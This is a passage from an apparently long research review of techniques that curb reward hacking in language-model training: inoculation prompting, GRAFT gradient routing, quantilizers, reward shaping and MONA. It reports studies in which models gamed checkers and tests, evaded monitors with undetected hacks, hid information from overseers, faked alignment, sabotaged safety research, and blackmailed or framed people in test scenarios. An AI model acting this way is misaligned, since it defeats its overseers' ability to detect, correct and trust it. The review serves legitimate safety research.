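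The best result in reinforcement learning comes from *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable checker. The training prompt told the model that it could override the checking code to make it always report success. Two Qwen models, which had already learned a tendency to hack from fine-tuning, hacked nearly 100% of the time with the prompt and almost never without it.

However, inoculation hurt the models' ability to solve the puzzles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the true score fell early in training and recovered only partly, whereas it kept improving when tampering was penalized instead. This is probably because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a puzzle once every answer is a successful hack, and a model that keeps overriding the checker gets little practice at arithmetic. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the fixed answers can teach a skill and a bad habit together, and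 the prompt can suppress only the habit.

Recontextualization is meant to avoid this problem by using two prompts. The policy writes its answers under a prompt that discourages hacking, and is then updated as if it had written them under a prompt that permits hacking. The policy still practices the task, and any hacks it produces anyway are treated as permitted. Tan and colleagues cite encouraging early results, but a claim about recontextualization needs its own tests because the method trains on different answers than inoculation prompting does.

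The claim that the model hacks less without the prompt therefore holds for supervised fine-tuning on a known type of hack, but it is unproven for reinforcement learning. Countdown-Code supports it in one simple environment, but Wong and colleagues found that the same method can fail almost completely with another seed. Longer training is an obvious next test, because Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs that the protection weakens with more steps.

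### Spread to other misbehavior

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Inoculation prompting might prevent this even if the model keeps reward hacking.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the main experiment on reward hacking in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, a later replication, they used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments with loopholes, and put hints about the hacks in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Models that learned to hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research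 and reasoned about harmful goals. When the system prompt called hacking acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not develop the wider misbehavior. Inoculation prevented that misbehavior more reliably than the other remedies they tried.

Wong and colleagues point out that this experiment did not measure whether the models still hacked without the prompt or how well they did their tasks. It therefore supports the claim about spread but does not show that inoculation stops reward hacking.

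The replication in *Shallow Beliefs* used Llama 3.3 70B and coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, with five training runs per condition. It then tested for misbehavior in three ways. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role. The third test was a set of 101 automated conversations meant to elicit deception and other bad conduct. Models that learned to hack without inoculation misbehaved more than before. Inoculated models hacked as much in training, but their misbehavior scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

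In a replication, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Their results may differ from the original ones because the models and environments were different, but nobody has identified which difference matters.

Results are more consistent in supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil assistant" prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward-hacking examples and odd artistic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt also worked on two other models.

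This is the best supported of the three claims, if it is limited to ordinary prompts and takes the failed replication into account. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Documents in place of the prompt

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the training prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether a model could instead learn beforehand that hacking is acceptable, and so be protected in any later training. Claude models wrote roughly 56,000 documents, including invented magazine articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The researchers trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

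The documents led the model to describe hacking favorably, defend this view in debates, and judge its own hacks more leniently than the original model did. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than a model trained without them. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. It also learned to hack sooner.

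Documents of this kind can sometimes steer later learning. In a control experiment, the researchers wrote documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. A model that read them and then learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but not break an old one, and that the model had already learned to associate hacking with bad character in its original training. Testing one model with one set of documents isn't enough to settle this, and a larger or more specific set might work better.

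On this evidence, documents cannot replace the prompt. The result also means that if a model gives a relaxed answer when asked what it thinks of reward hacking, testers cannot conclude that inoculation has worked.

### Misbehavior under other prompts

If training ties a model's misbehavior to a prompt, that prompt or a similar one should bring the misbehavior back. Tan and colleagues saw this in their first experiments. Their model trained on insecure code behaved well with no system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought out broad misbehavior. "You write secure code" also did so to some degree, even though it describes the opposite of what the model had learned.

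*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) tested models inoculated against insecure code, a Hitler persona and obvious lies. The models looked safe on the standard questions used to detect emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. But the inoculation prompt brought the misbehavior back in all three cases. So did harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning.

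Other remedies besides inoculation have this flaw. Dubiński and colleagues also diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as happens to bad examples in most real training. They tested the models on the standard questions, with and without an instruction to write each answer inside a Python template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | With the Python template | Without it |
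|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

The template asks for nothing harmful and only resembles the training data. A tester who used only the standard questions would have passed all four models. Training the model on 10,000 helpful conversations after training it on the insecure code did not remove the problem.

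These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how much misbehavior remains after reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training on answers the model had written itself and, separately, by including written reasoning in the training data. Both changes generally reduced the hidden misbehavior but did not eliminate it. Inoculation may still be worth using, because it lowered the rate of misbehavior even when a trigger was present.

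An inoculated model can still misbehave under prompts other than the inoculation prompt. This matters especially for coding models, because the triggers may look like ordinary requests. In one inoculation prompt, Wichers and colleagues told the model that its code would be judged on whether it passed a test, and programmers regularly tell coding agents something similar. A fair test of an inoculated model should therefore include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it, its opposite, and realistic requests that share its wording or format.

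### A prompt that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes tried to keep the trigger out of users' reach. Their method, neologism inoculation prompting, replaces the English prompt with an invented word:

1. Add a new token, the basic unit of text that a model reads, to the model's vocabulary. Train only the numbers that represent the token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behavior, until the model treats it as a name for that behavior.
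2. Fine-tune the model with the new token as the whole system prompt on every bad example, and mix in clean examples.
3. Delete the token before release. Whatever a user types, the software can no longer turn it into that token.

The method worked well against reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English inoculation prompt, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for one inoculated with the new token. Results on other tasks were mixed. The next table shows how often the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model misbehaved when the researchers asked it to in English.

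| Training data | Before training | No inoculation | English prompt | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming evaluation metrics (misaligned answers) | 12.0% | 30.4% | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Hard-coding test outputs | 31.5% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 51% | 73.2% | 50.3% | 61.5% |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

For hard-coding, the new token brought the model back to about its rate before training, when it was only following the typed instruction. The method did not do this for Gemma, which still hard-coded 74% of the time, compared with 97% before any training. Results also depended on luck. With four tokens trained in the same way, Qwen hard-coded between 4% and 14% of the time when not asked to, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick a good token in advance.

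The method failed on flattery and harassment. Even without a typed trigger, the Qwen model agreed with 27.4% of users' wrong answers, only slightly less than the 29.8% without inoculation. An inoculation prompt in English had cut this to 17.7%. Deleting the token keeps it from triggering the behavior, but here the model had already begun to show the behavior without the token. A third model, OLMo, also lost some of the useful behavior that its training data were meant to teach.

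The method hides bad behavior without removing it. When Africa and Holmes put the deleted token back, the misbehavior returned. They also gave an attacker the model's parameters and used an automated search to write a system prompt for the sports task. The search failed on Qwen. On Gemma it restored nearly as much dangerous advice as it did in a model inoculated in English, and on OLMo about half as much. The prompts it found were strange enough that a simple filter might catch them, but a filter would not protect a model whose parameters are public. GRAFT, a form of gradient routing, is meant to delete the behavior.

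## Gradient routing

Inoculation prompting ties an unwanted behavior to a prompt but leaves the behavior in the model. Gradient routing aims to confine the behavior to parameters that the developer can delete after training. When researchers introduced the technique in 2024, their only reinforcement learning test used a tiny model that moved around a five-by-five grid. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used it in pretraining to keep dangerous knowledge in modules that developers can switch on or off.

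In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues applied gradient routing to reward hacking in language models (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). They claim that their method, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), can remove hacks the monitor misses as well as those it catches. Outsiders have barely tested this claim.

### How GRAFT works

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of new neurons to every layer. The "retain" set should learn the task, and the "forget" set should learn the hacks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Each training step goes as follows:

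1. With both sets switched on, the policy writes groups of answers to problems in the target environment, where there may be loopholes.
2. With only the retain set switched on, the policy answers problems in an "anchor" environment that has no loophole. This trains the configuration that the developer will release.
3. A monitor flags suspected hacks among the answers from the target environment. Their rewards stay the same.
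4. GRPO computes the advantages with one change. It subtracts the average reward of the group's unflagged answers instead of the average of the whole group.
5. Unflagged answers update both sets. Flagged answers update only the forget set, at double strength. Anchor answers update only the retain set.

After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

The earlier comparison of penalties with screening used a group of four answers: two honest failures with a reward of 0.5 each, and an honest success and a flagged hack with 3.5 each. Subtracting the unflagged answers' average of 1.5 from each reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of all four rewards, also 1.5, gives advantages of −0.67 for each failure and +1.33 for both the success and the hack. The retain set learns only from the three honest answers, whose advantages add up to zero. Ordinary GRPO would give those three −1,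 −1 and +1, so the retain set's updates would discourage answers more than encourage them. Ward and colleagues found that this imbalance made the released configuration less stable.

Step 5 doubles the update strength to keep the monitor from influencing the reward indirectly. An unflagged answer changes both sets of neurons, so a flagged answer that changed only one set at normal strength would get about half as much reinforcement, and undetected hacks would spread faster than detected ones. Rebuilding GRAFT also requires modifying Adam, the standard rule for updating parameters, because Adam rescales each update by its usual size and would cancel the doubling.

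### Why the monitor stays out of the reward

The experiments with penalties showed that a policy can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that more training can strengthen this evasion when breaking safety rules still raises average reward after penalties. It also argues that a better monitor helps but does not solve the underlying problem.

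Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question-answering environment for SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about color, a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". The penalty here is 10 points per flagged answer. The table shows the rewards for some answers to "What color is a banana?" with and without the penalty.

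| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

With no intervention, the policy often used both "indeed" and "actually". With the penalty, it stopped using "actually" and used "indeed" consistently. A bonus of 0.1 can still matter next to a penalty of 10 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Once the flagged words have disappeared, a group might contain two plain correct answers and two with "indeed". The plain answers then get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, the same as if the bonus had been 10.

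Under GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" both keep their reward of 1.1, so the policy gains nothing by switching to the word the monitor misses. However, deleting the forget set may not remove both words, because answers with "indeed" also update the retain set.

### The arithmetic puzzle

The largest reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and Countdown-Code, the puzzle with an editable checker. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data from the original Countdown-Code experiments, which included some cheating solutions, and it then hacked in 4.7% of its answers. It could replace the test with one that always passes, delete the rule that each number must be used once, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every hack of the first kind and none of the others. The anchor environment consisted of programming problems from the practice site LeetCode.

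| Training method | Seeds | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | more than 50% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | 3 | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3 | about 22% |
| GRAFT without the anchor environment | 3 | 0.4% |
| GRAFT | 8 | 1.6% |

The penalized policies never used a test that always passes, but they learned to delete the rule about the numbers instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags would have picked a penalized model as the best alternative to GRAFT. That model cheated in 28% of its answers when every kind of hack is counted.

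The comparison with "GRAFT without routing" is the most informative. In that version, every answer updated both sets, and the researchers still deleted one set afterwards. It used the same learning rate as GRAFT and solved about as many puzzles, so routing most likely explains the drop from 22% to 1.6%. The comparison with the penalty is harder to interpret because the researchers tuned each method's learning rate separately, and GRAFT's was only a third as high as the penalty's.

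On puzzles where hacking was impossible, the solve rate rose by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. (An appendix gives 60.2% before and 79.2% after, a gain of 19 points, but does not specify which version of the puzzle.) Ward and colleagues did not train a baseline without the loophole, so nobody can calculate how much of the possible honest improvement GRAFT preserved.

During training, with both sets switched on, the policy used always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers, but the kinds of hack that the monitor misses never spread. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GRAFT does not teach evasion. It provides little evidence about whether deletion removes undetected hacks, because there were hardly any to remove.

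GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting also depends on the environment. When only half of the puzzles had a loophole, inoculation matched GRAFT on both hacking and solving. This fits the earlier finding that inoculated models get little practice at the real task if they can hack every puzzle.

The forget set seems to have learned something broader than one trick. Ward and colleagues gave the trained model LeetCode problems with an editable test file. With both sets on, the model hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by hard-coding expected answers, which had not been possible in the puzzles. Deleting the forget set reduced the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%. But in four of five versions with a less familiar prompt format, the forget set caused almost no extra hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

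### Undetected hacks in small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M in six simple environments, including the one with color questions. Undetected hacks appeared during training in some cases, so these experiments are a better test of deletion. Penalties and screening nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates of the methods tested and still improved on the starting model's task performance.

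The monitor did affect some rewards in these runs, however. The researchers had trouble designing suitable anchor environments for such a weak model, so they used the target environment itself as the anchor, with only the retain set switched on, and deducted 2 points from flagged answers. One answer in five came from this penalized training. A separate experiment used questions without the loophole as the anchor, so the monitor had no effect on any reward. GRAFT again ended with no hacking, although some of the improvement on the task may have come from the anchor questions.

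A policy that already earns full reward from detected hacks has little to gain from undetected ones, which probably explains the Qwen3-8B result. This cannot explain the results in the small environments where undetected hacks kept appearing. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set might work like an inoculation prompt there. If the forget set already makes undetected hacks likely, reinforcing them requires little change to the retain set. They also suggest that the forget set might absorb most of each update because it contains features useful for hacking, but they have limited evidence for either explanation.

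Both explanations require detected and undetected hacks to be similar enough that what the model learns from one kind applies to the other. In an environment where the model adds numbers and can earn a bonus with the same four words, the monitor originally caught only "indeed". When the researchers made the monitor catch the other three words and miss "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. A similar reversal did little harm in two other environments. The researchers attribute this to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks.

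A developer may not be able to tell in advance which case applies. In the color-question environment, the monitor missed four-fifths of the hacks the model produced before training, yet GRAFT worked.

Random misses did less damage. The researchers reduced the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level, though often with worse task performance. Even at 10%, it often cut hacking substantially.

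### Fine-tuning a larger model

Ward and colleagues tested a version of GRAFT for supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. The training data were recorded runs by frontier models on long coding tasks, half of which involved hacks. They labelled a random fifth of the hacks and let those examples update only the forget set. The unlabelled hacks stayed in the data and mostly updated both sets.

They then gave the trained models 99 new tasks with exploitable tests and prompted them to look for a shortcut. The model trained with GRAFT hacked none of them. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30%, while GRAFT without routing hacked about 80%. GRAFT also matched the solve rate of perfect filtering.

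Zero hacks in 99 tasks could still mean a true rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers trained only one seed per method. They also chose the labelled hacks at random, which made the test easier than it would be with a real monitor, whose misses follow patterns. Without the prompt that asked for shortcuts, most methods hacked less than about 5% of the tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than full GRAFT. Developers also may not want a model that refuses to hack on request, since a security tester might have a good reason to ask.

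### Where GRAFT fails and what it costs

GRAFT does not change the rewards, so it cannot help a policy that no longer attempts the task. One of the small environments rewarded the model for copying a list instead of sorting it. In a harder version, the prompt gave no obvious sign of which lists this worked on. The model copied every list, so it got no training on sorting and had no useful ability left after deletion. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile on more of the lists.

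Even when hacking is less extreme, GRAFT often performs worse on the task than a penalty does. Unflagged answers update both sets, so the forget set may learn useful skills that the developer then deletes. Training the released configuration on anchor problems is meant to limit this loss. Leaving those problems out made no significant difference in the Qwen3-8B experiment. But it reduced task performance to nearly zero in two of the small environments, and left the model worse than before training in another. Developers may struggle to find an anchor environment they know has no loopholes.

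With efficient code, processing an answer takes about as much computation as in ordinary training with the same number of new parameters. However, some of the small runs had to continue after the reward had levelled off, because the released configuration didn't stop hacking until then.

In their summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say their experiments were limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitors in reinforcement learning were short programs with known blind spots, not language models acting as judges. The policies gave single answers instead of working through many steps with tools. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so their results do not show how often a developer would need GRAFT instead of a penalty.

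### Outside tests

Africa and Holmes ran the only known outside test of GRAFT, comparing it with their own method, which replaces an inoculation prompt with an invented token. They used supervised fine-tuning, with three seeds for each of three models. The table shows their results after training on programs that hard-code the expected outputs.

| Model | Hard-coded, GRAFT | Hard-coded, new token | Correct programs, GRAFT | Correct programs, new token |
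|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 65.1% |
| Gemma | 2.3% | 5.4% | 32.3% | 62.8% |
| OLMo | 4.7% | 5.6% | 49.9% | 55.6% |

Africa and Holmes mark the Qwen result for GRAFT as a failed run. The model wrote almost no working programs, so its hack rate of zero does not show that GRAFT worked. On Gemma, GRAFT cut hard-coding by a few points more than the token did but kept only about half as many correct programs. GRAFT did much better on harassment, where the token had failed. When prompts did not ask for harassment, Qwen's replies scored 3.8 out of 100 for it after GRAFT and 20.2 with the token.

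The poor results on programming are consistent with Ward and colleagues' warning that deletion can remove useful skills. How Africa and Holmes set up GRAFT may also partly explain the results, since they were testing it as a rival to their own method.

*Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026), a TIME story published on 5 November, reported on an unpublished study of a training technique that discourages cheating. The technique was probably not GRAFT, because the GRAFT paper had been public since October.

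No outside group is known to have repeated the reinforcement-learning experiments. The code is public. Each Qwen3-8B run takes two to four hours on a single H200, a data-center GPU, so a replication with more seeds and a different monitor would take little compute.

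## Resistance claims that rest on a proof

The evidence for GRAFT and the other methods so far is mostly experimental, and experiments cover only the loopholes that somebody planted or noticed, while a proof could cover the rest. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that no proof can show that an imperfect reward is safe for every policy, so each guarantee below restricts how far the answers can move from the starting model's, what the developer adds to the reward, or how far ahead training looks. The proofs are short and correct. The difficulty is whether their conditions hold, as it was with OCB2, whose proof relied on a general result that did not apply to it.

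### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose each answer is a hack with probability p, independently of the others. The chosen answer can be a hack only if at least one of the n answers is. The probability that none of them is a hack is (1 − p)^n, so

probability of choosing a hack ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n

This holds for any reward, including one that prefers every hack to every honest answer.

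Before training, the Qwen3-4B model that Wong and colleagues used in December 2025 hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, which gives a bound of about 1.4% for n = 16 and about 21% for n = 256. The model may hack some problems more often than others, but the formula still limits the average hack rate if p is the average over all problems. The bound for a single problem can be much higher. If the model hacks one problem 5% of the time, the bound for that problem is 56% at n = 16.

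The same model reached a hack rate of about 79% after reinforcement learning. The bound does not apply to reinforcement learning because it assumes that p stays fixed, and each update changes p. The policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so at its starting rate it had a 21% chance of producing at least one hack or attempted hack in any step, and a 90% chance within ten steps. Updates could then reinforce the successful hacks.

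A developer who uses only best-of-n can use the bound to make a claim that others can check. If about 76,000 answers from the starting model contain no hacks, p is almost certainly low enough to keep the hack rate at n = 256 below 1%. This test requires a reliable way to recognize hacks and a sample of problems like those the model will face. But the same bound also limits honest success. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 solves it at most 0.16% of the time. Developers use reinforcement learning to get past that limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

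### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general way to limit optimization, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people would normally do or what a starting model would write. It ranks these actions by expected utility (here, the proxy reward) and picks at random from a top fraction of them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

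Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and q for the share that the quantilizer keeps. Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q. Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that the proxy overlooks, as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer's average cost is then at most

Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × the average cost under D

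A q-quantilizer has at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the cost is unknown. If each hack counts as a cost of 1 and the base distribution hacks at rate p, the quantilizer's hack rate is at most p/q.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy reward. If a strategy chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, an adversary could place the entire hidden cost on that action and break the guarantee. The best strategy therefore raises the highest-scoring actions to that limit and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n obeys the same limit with q = 1/n but achieves a lower proxy reward. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 averages 0.91 and a 0.1-quantilizer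 averages 0.95.

The loss in performance depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution already causes. The table uses the same evenly spread scores and an invented average hidden harm of 0.01.

| Share kept (q) | Average proxy reward | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
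| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

Lowering q below 0.1 raises the proxy reward only slightly, while the possible harm grows tenfold. To choose q well, the developer must know how often the starting model hacks. If it hacks often, the bound is of little use. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-8B already hacked in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning, so a 0.1-quantilizer built on it could hack 47% of the time without violating the theorem.

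Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent takes ten steps and quantilizes each one at q = 0.1, a particular ten-step plan can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but requires generating and scoring many complete plans.

Taylor's result concerns cases where the proxy can overrate an action but not underrate it by much. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines other cases. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this last case is the realistic one for a fully autonomous system, whose actions can have far-reaching consequences.

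Carey also trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers had higher true scores than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. But plain imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, including pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. The quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the third, where a simulated robot hops forward. Lack of data may partly explain the pinball result, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games. The theorem is strongest when the trained model is nearly the same as its starting point, so it gives little help to a developer who wants a model that is both safe and much better than that starting point.

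### Added rewards that cannot change the goal

Developers often add small rewards for progress because an agent learns slowly from a single reward at the end of a long task. The added rewards can create new hacks. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of added reward never causes this. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from s to the next situation s′ then earns an extra

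F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which training discounts each later reward. The proof adds up these extras over a whole run through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, or that the run ends in a situation with potential zero. Every policy that starts in the same place therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. With no discounting, a cyclist who rides 1 km closer gains 1 point and loses it again by riding back, so a full circle earns nothing.

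Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, this is the only form of added reward guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler added rewards without this guarantee.

The theorem holds even when the original reward is flawed. If overwriting the tests is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best after shaping, whatever potential the developer picks. A developer could correctly claim that "the added reward introduces no new optimal behavior" while the model learns to hack just as before.

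The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which may not be the one that training finds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several common algorithms, adding such a reward has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of each action's value. Those estimates influence what the learner tries first, so shaping could lead it to a hack sooner. When a language model gives one answer and the task ends, the method has no effect under GRPO. All answers to a problem start from the same state, so they receive the same extra −Φ(s₀), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average reward.

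### MONA's argument about incentives

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) limits how far ahead a system optimizes, whereas quantilizers limit how strongly it optimizes. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent multi-step hacks, such as writing an easy test now to pass it later. In their definition, at least two steps of a multi-step hack are necessary for the reward, and neither is enough alone.

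In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces action i according to all the rewards that follow it:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

(leaving out any discounting). MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval A, a judgment of how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task:

rᵢ + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The overseer may be a person or another model and is supposed to look far ahead, while the optimizer looks at one step only.

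The argument has three premises:

- Training credits each action only with its own immediate reward and approval.
- The overseer predicts the action's value without seeing what it led to.
- Each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

The theorem needs only the first two. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, later rewards do not count for the action, and no arrows lead back from later situations to the action's immediate reward or approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to arrange a future hack.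 It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do.

Farquhar and colleagues state that this does not rule out multi-step hacks. The setup for a hack may happen to earn a high immediate reward, and a model may also pursue hacks for reasons it learned elsewhere. In an invented example of the first problem from their coding task, a model writes tests and then code, which earns up to 1 point for passing them.

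| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests, while MONA favors neither the trivial nor the varied ones. But varied tests are harder to get right. If mistakes lower their reward to 0.09, MONA favors the trivial tests too, even though its one-step optimization involves no plan to hack.

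### The three experiments

The coding experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and used a second copy to judge whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used an already sorted list, and the "solution" returned its input unchanged. Models trained with MONA earned a lower proxy reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten seeds.

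In one MONA experiment, the model was told that it was a "bad programmer" so that it would start out weak and training could improve it. Without that prompt, ordinary training still led to hacking, but the model learned nothing new from MONA. But the hacking did depend on the model's initial habits. The follow-up, *MONA three month later*, reports that in early versions of this environment the model tried to hack so rarely that ordinary training also produced safe policies. In an auction environment with two agents, ordinary training never settled on the expected collusion, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

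The loan experiment tested whether a model would pass itself hidden information. The model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

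With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit. It wrote more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and changing only the nationality on an application changed its decisions. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and nationality had no effect. A monitor deducted points for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model hid the information even in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions. The penalty therefore did not cause the hiding, and the researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly.

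The last experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees this happen. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Ordinary training led to this hack and MONA did not. MONA also removed the hack when training began with a policy that always used it, so it did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack. However, the approval came from a policy that was optimal under the true reward, so it relied on knowledge of the right behavior that a developer's overseer may not have.

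### What MONA does not cover

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval that violated the second premise. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide, and used the result as the approval. The hack came back because the policy learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model. The proof doesn't apply here because the outcome influences the approval. A developer could easily make this mistake, since checking what an action led to is usually a good way to judge it.

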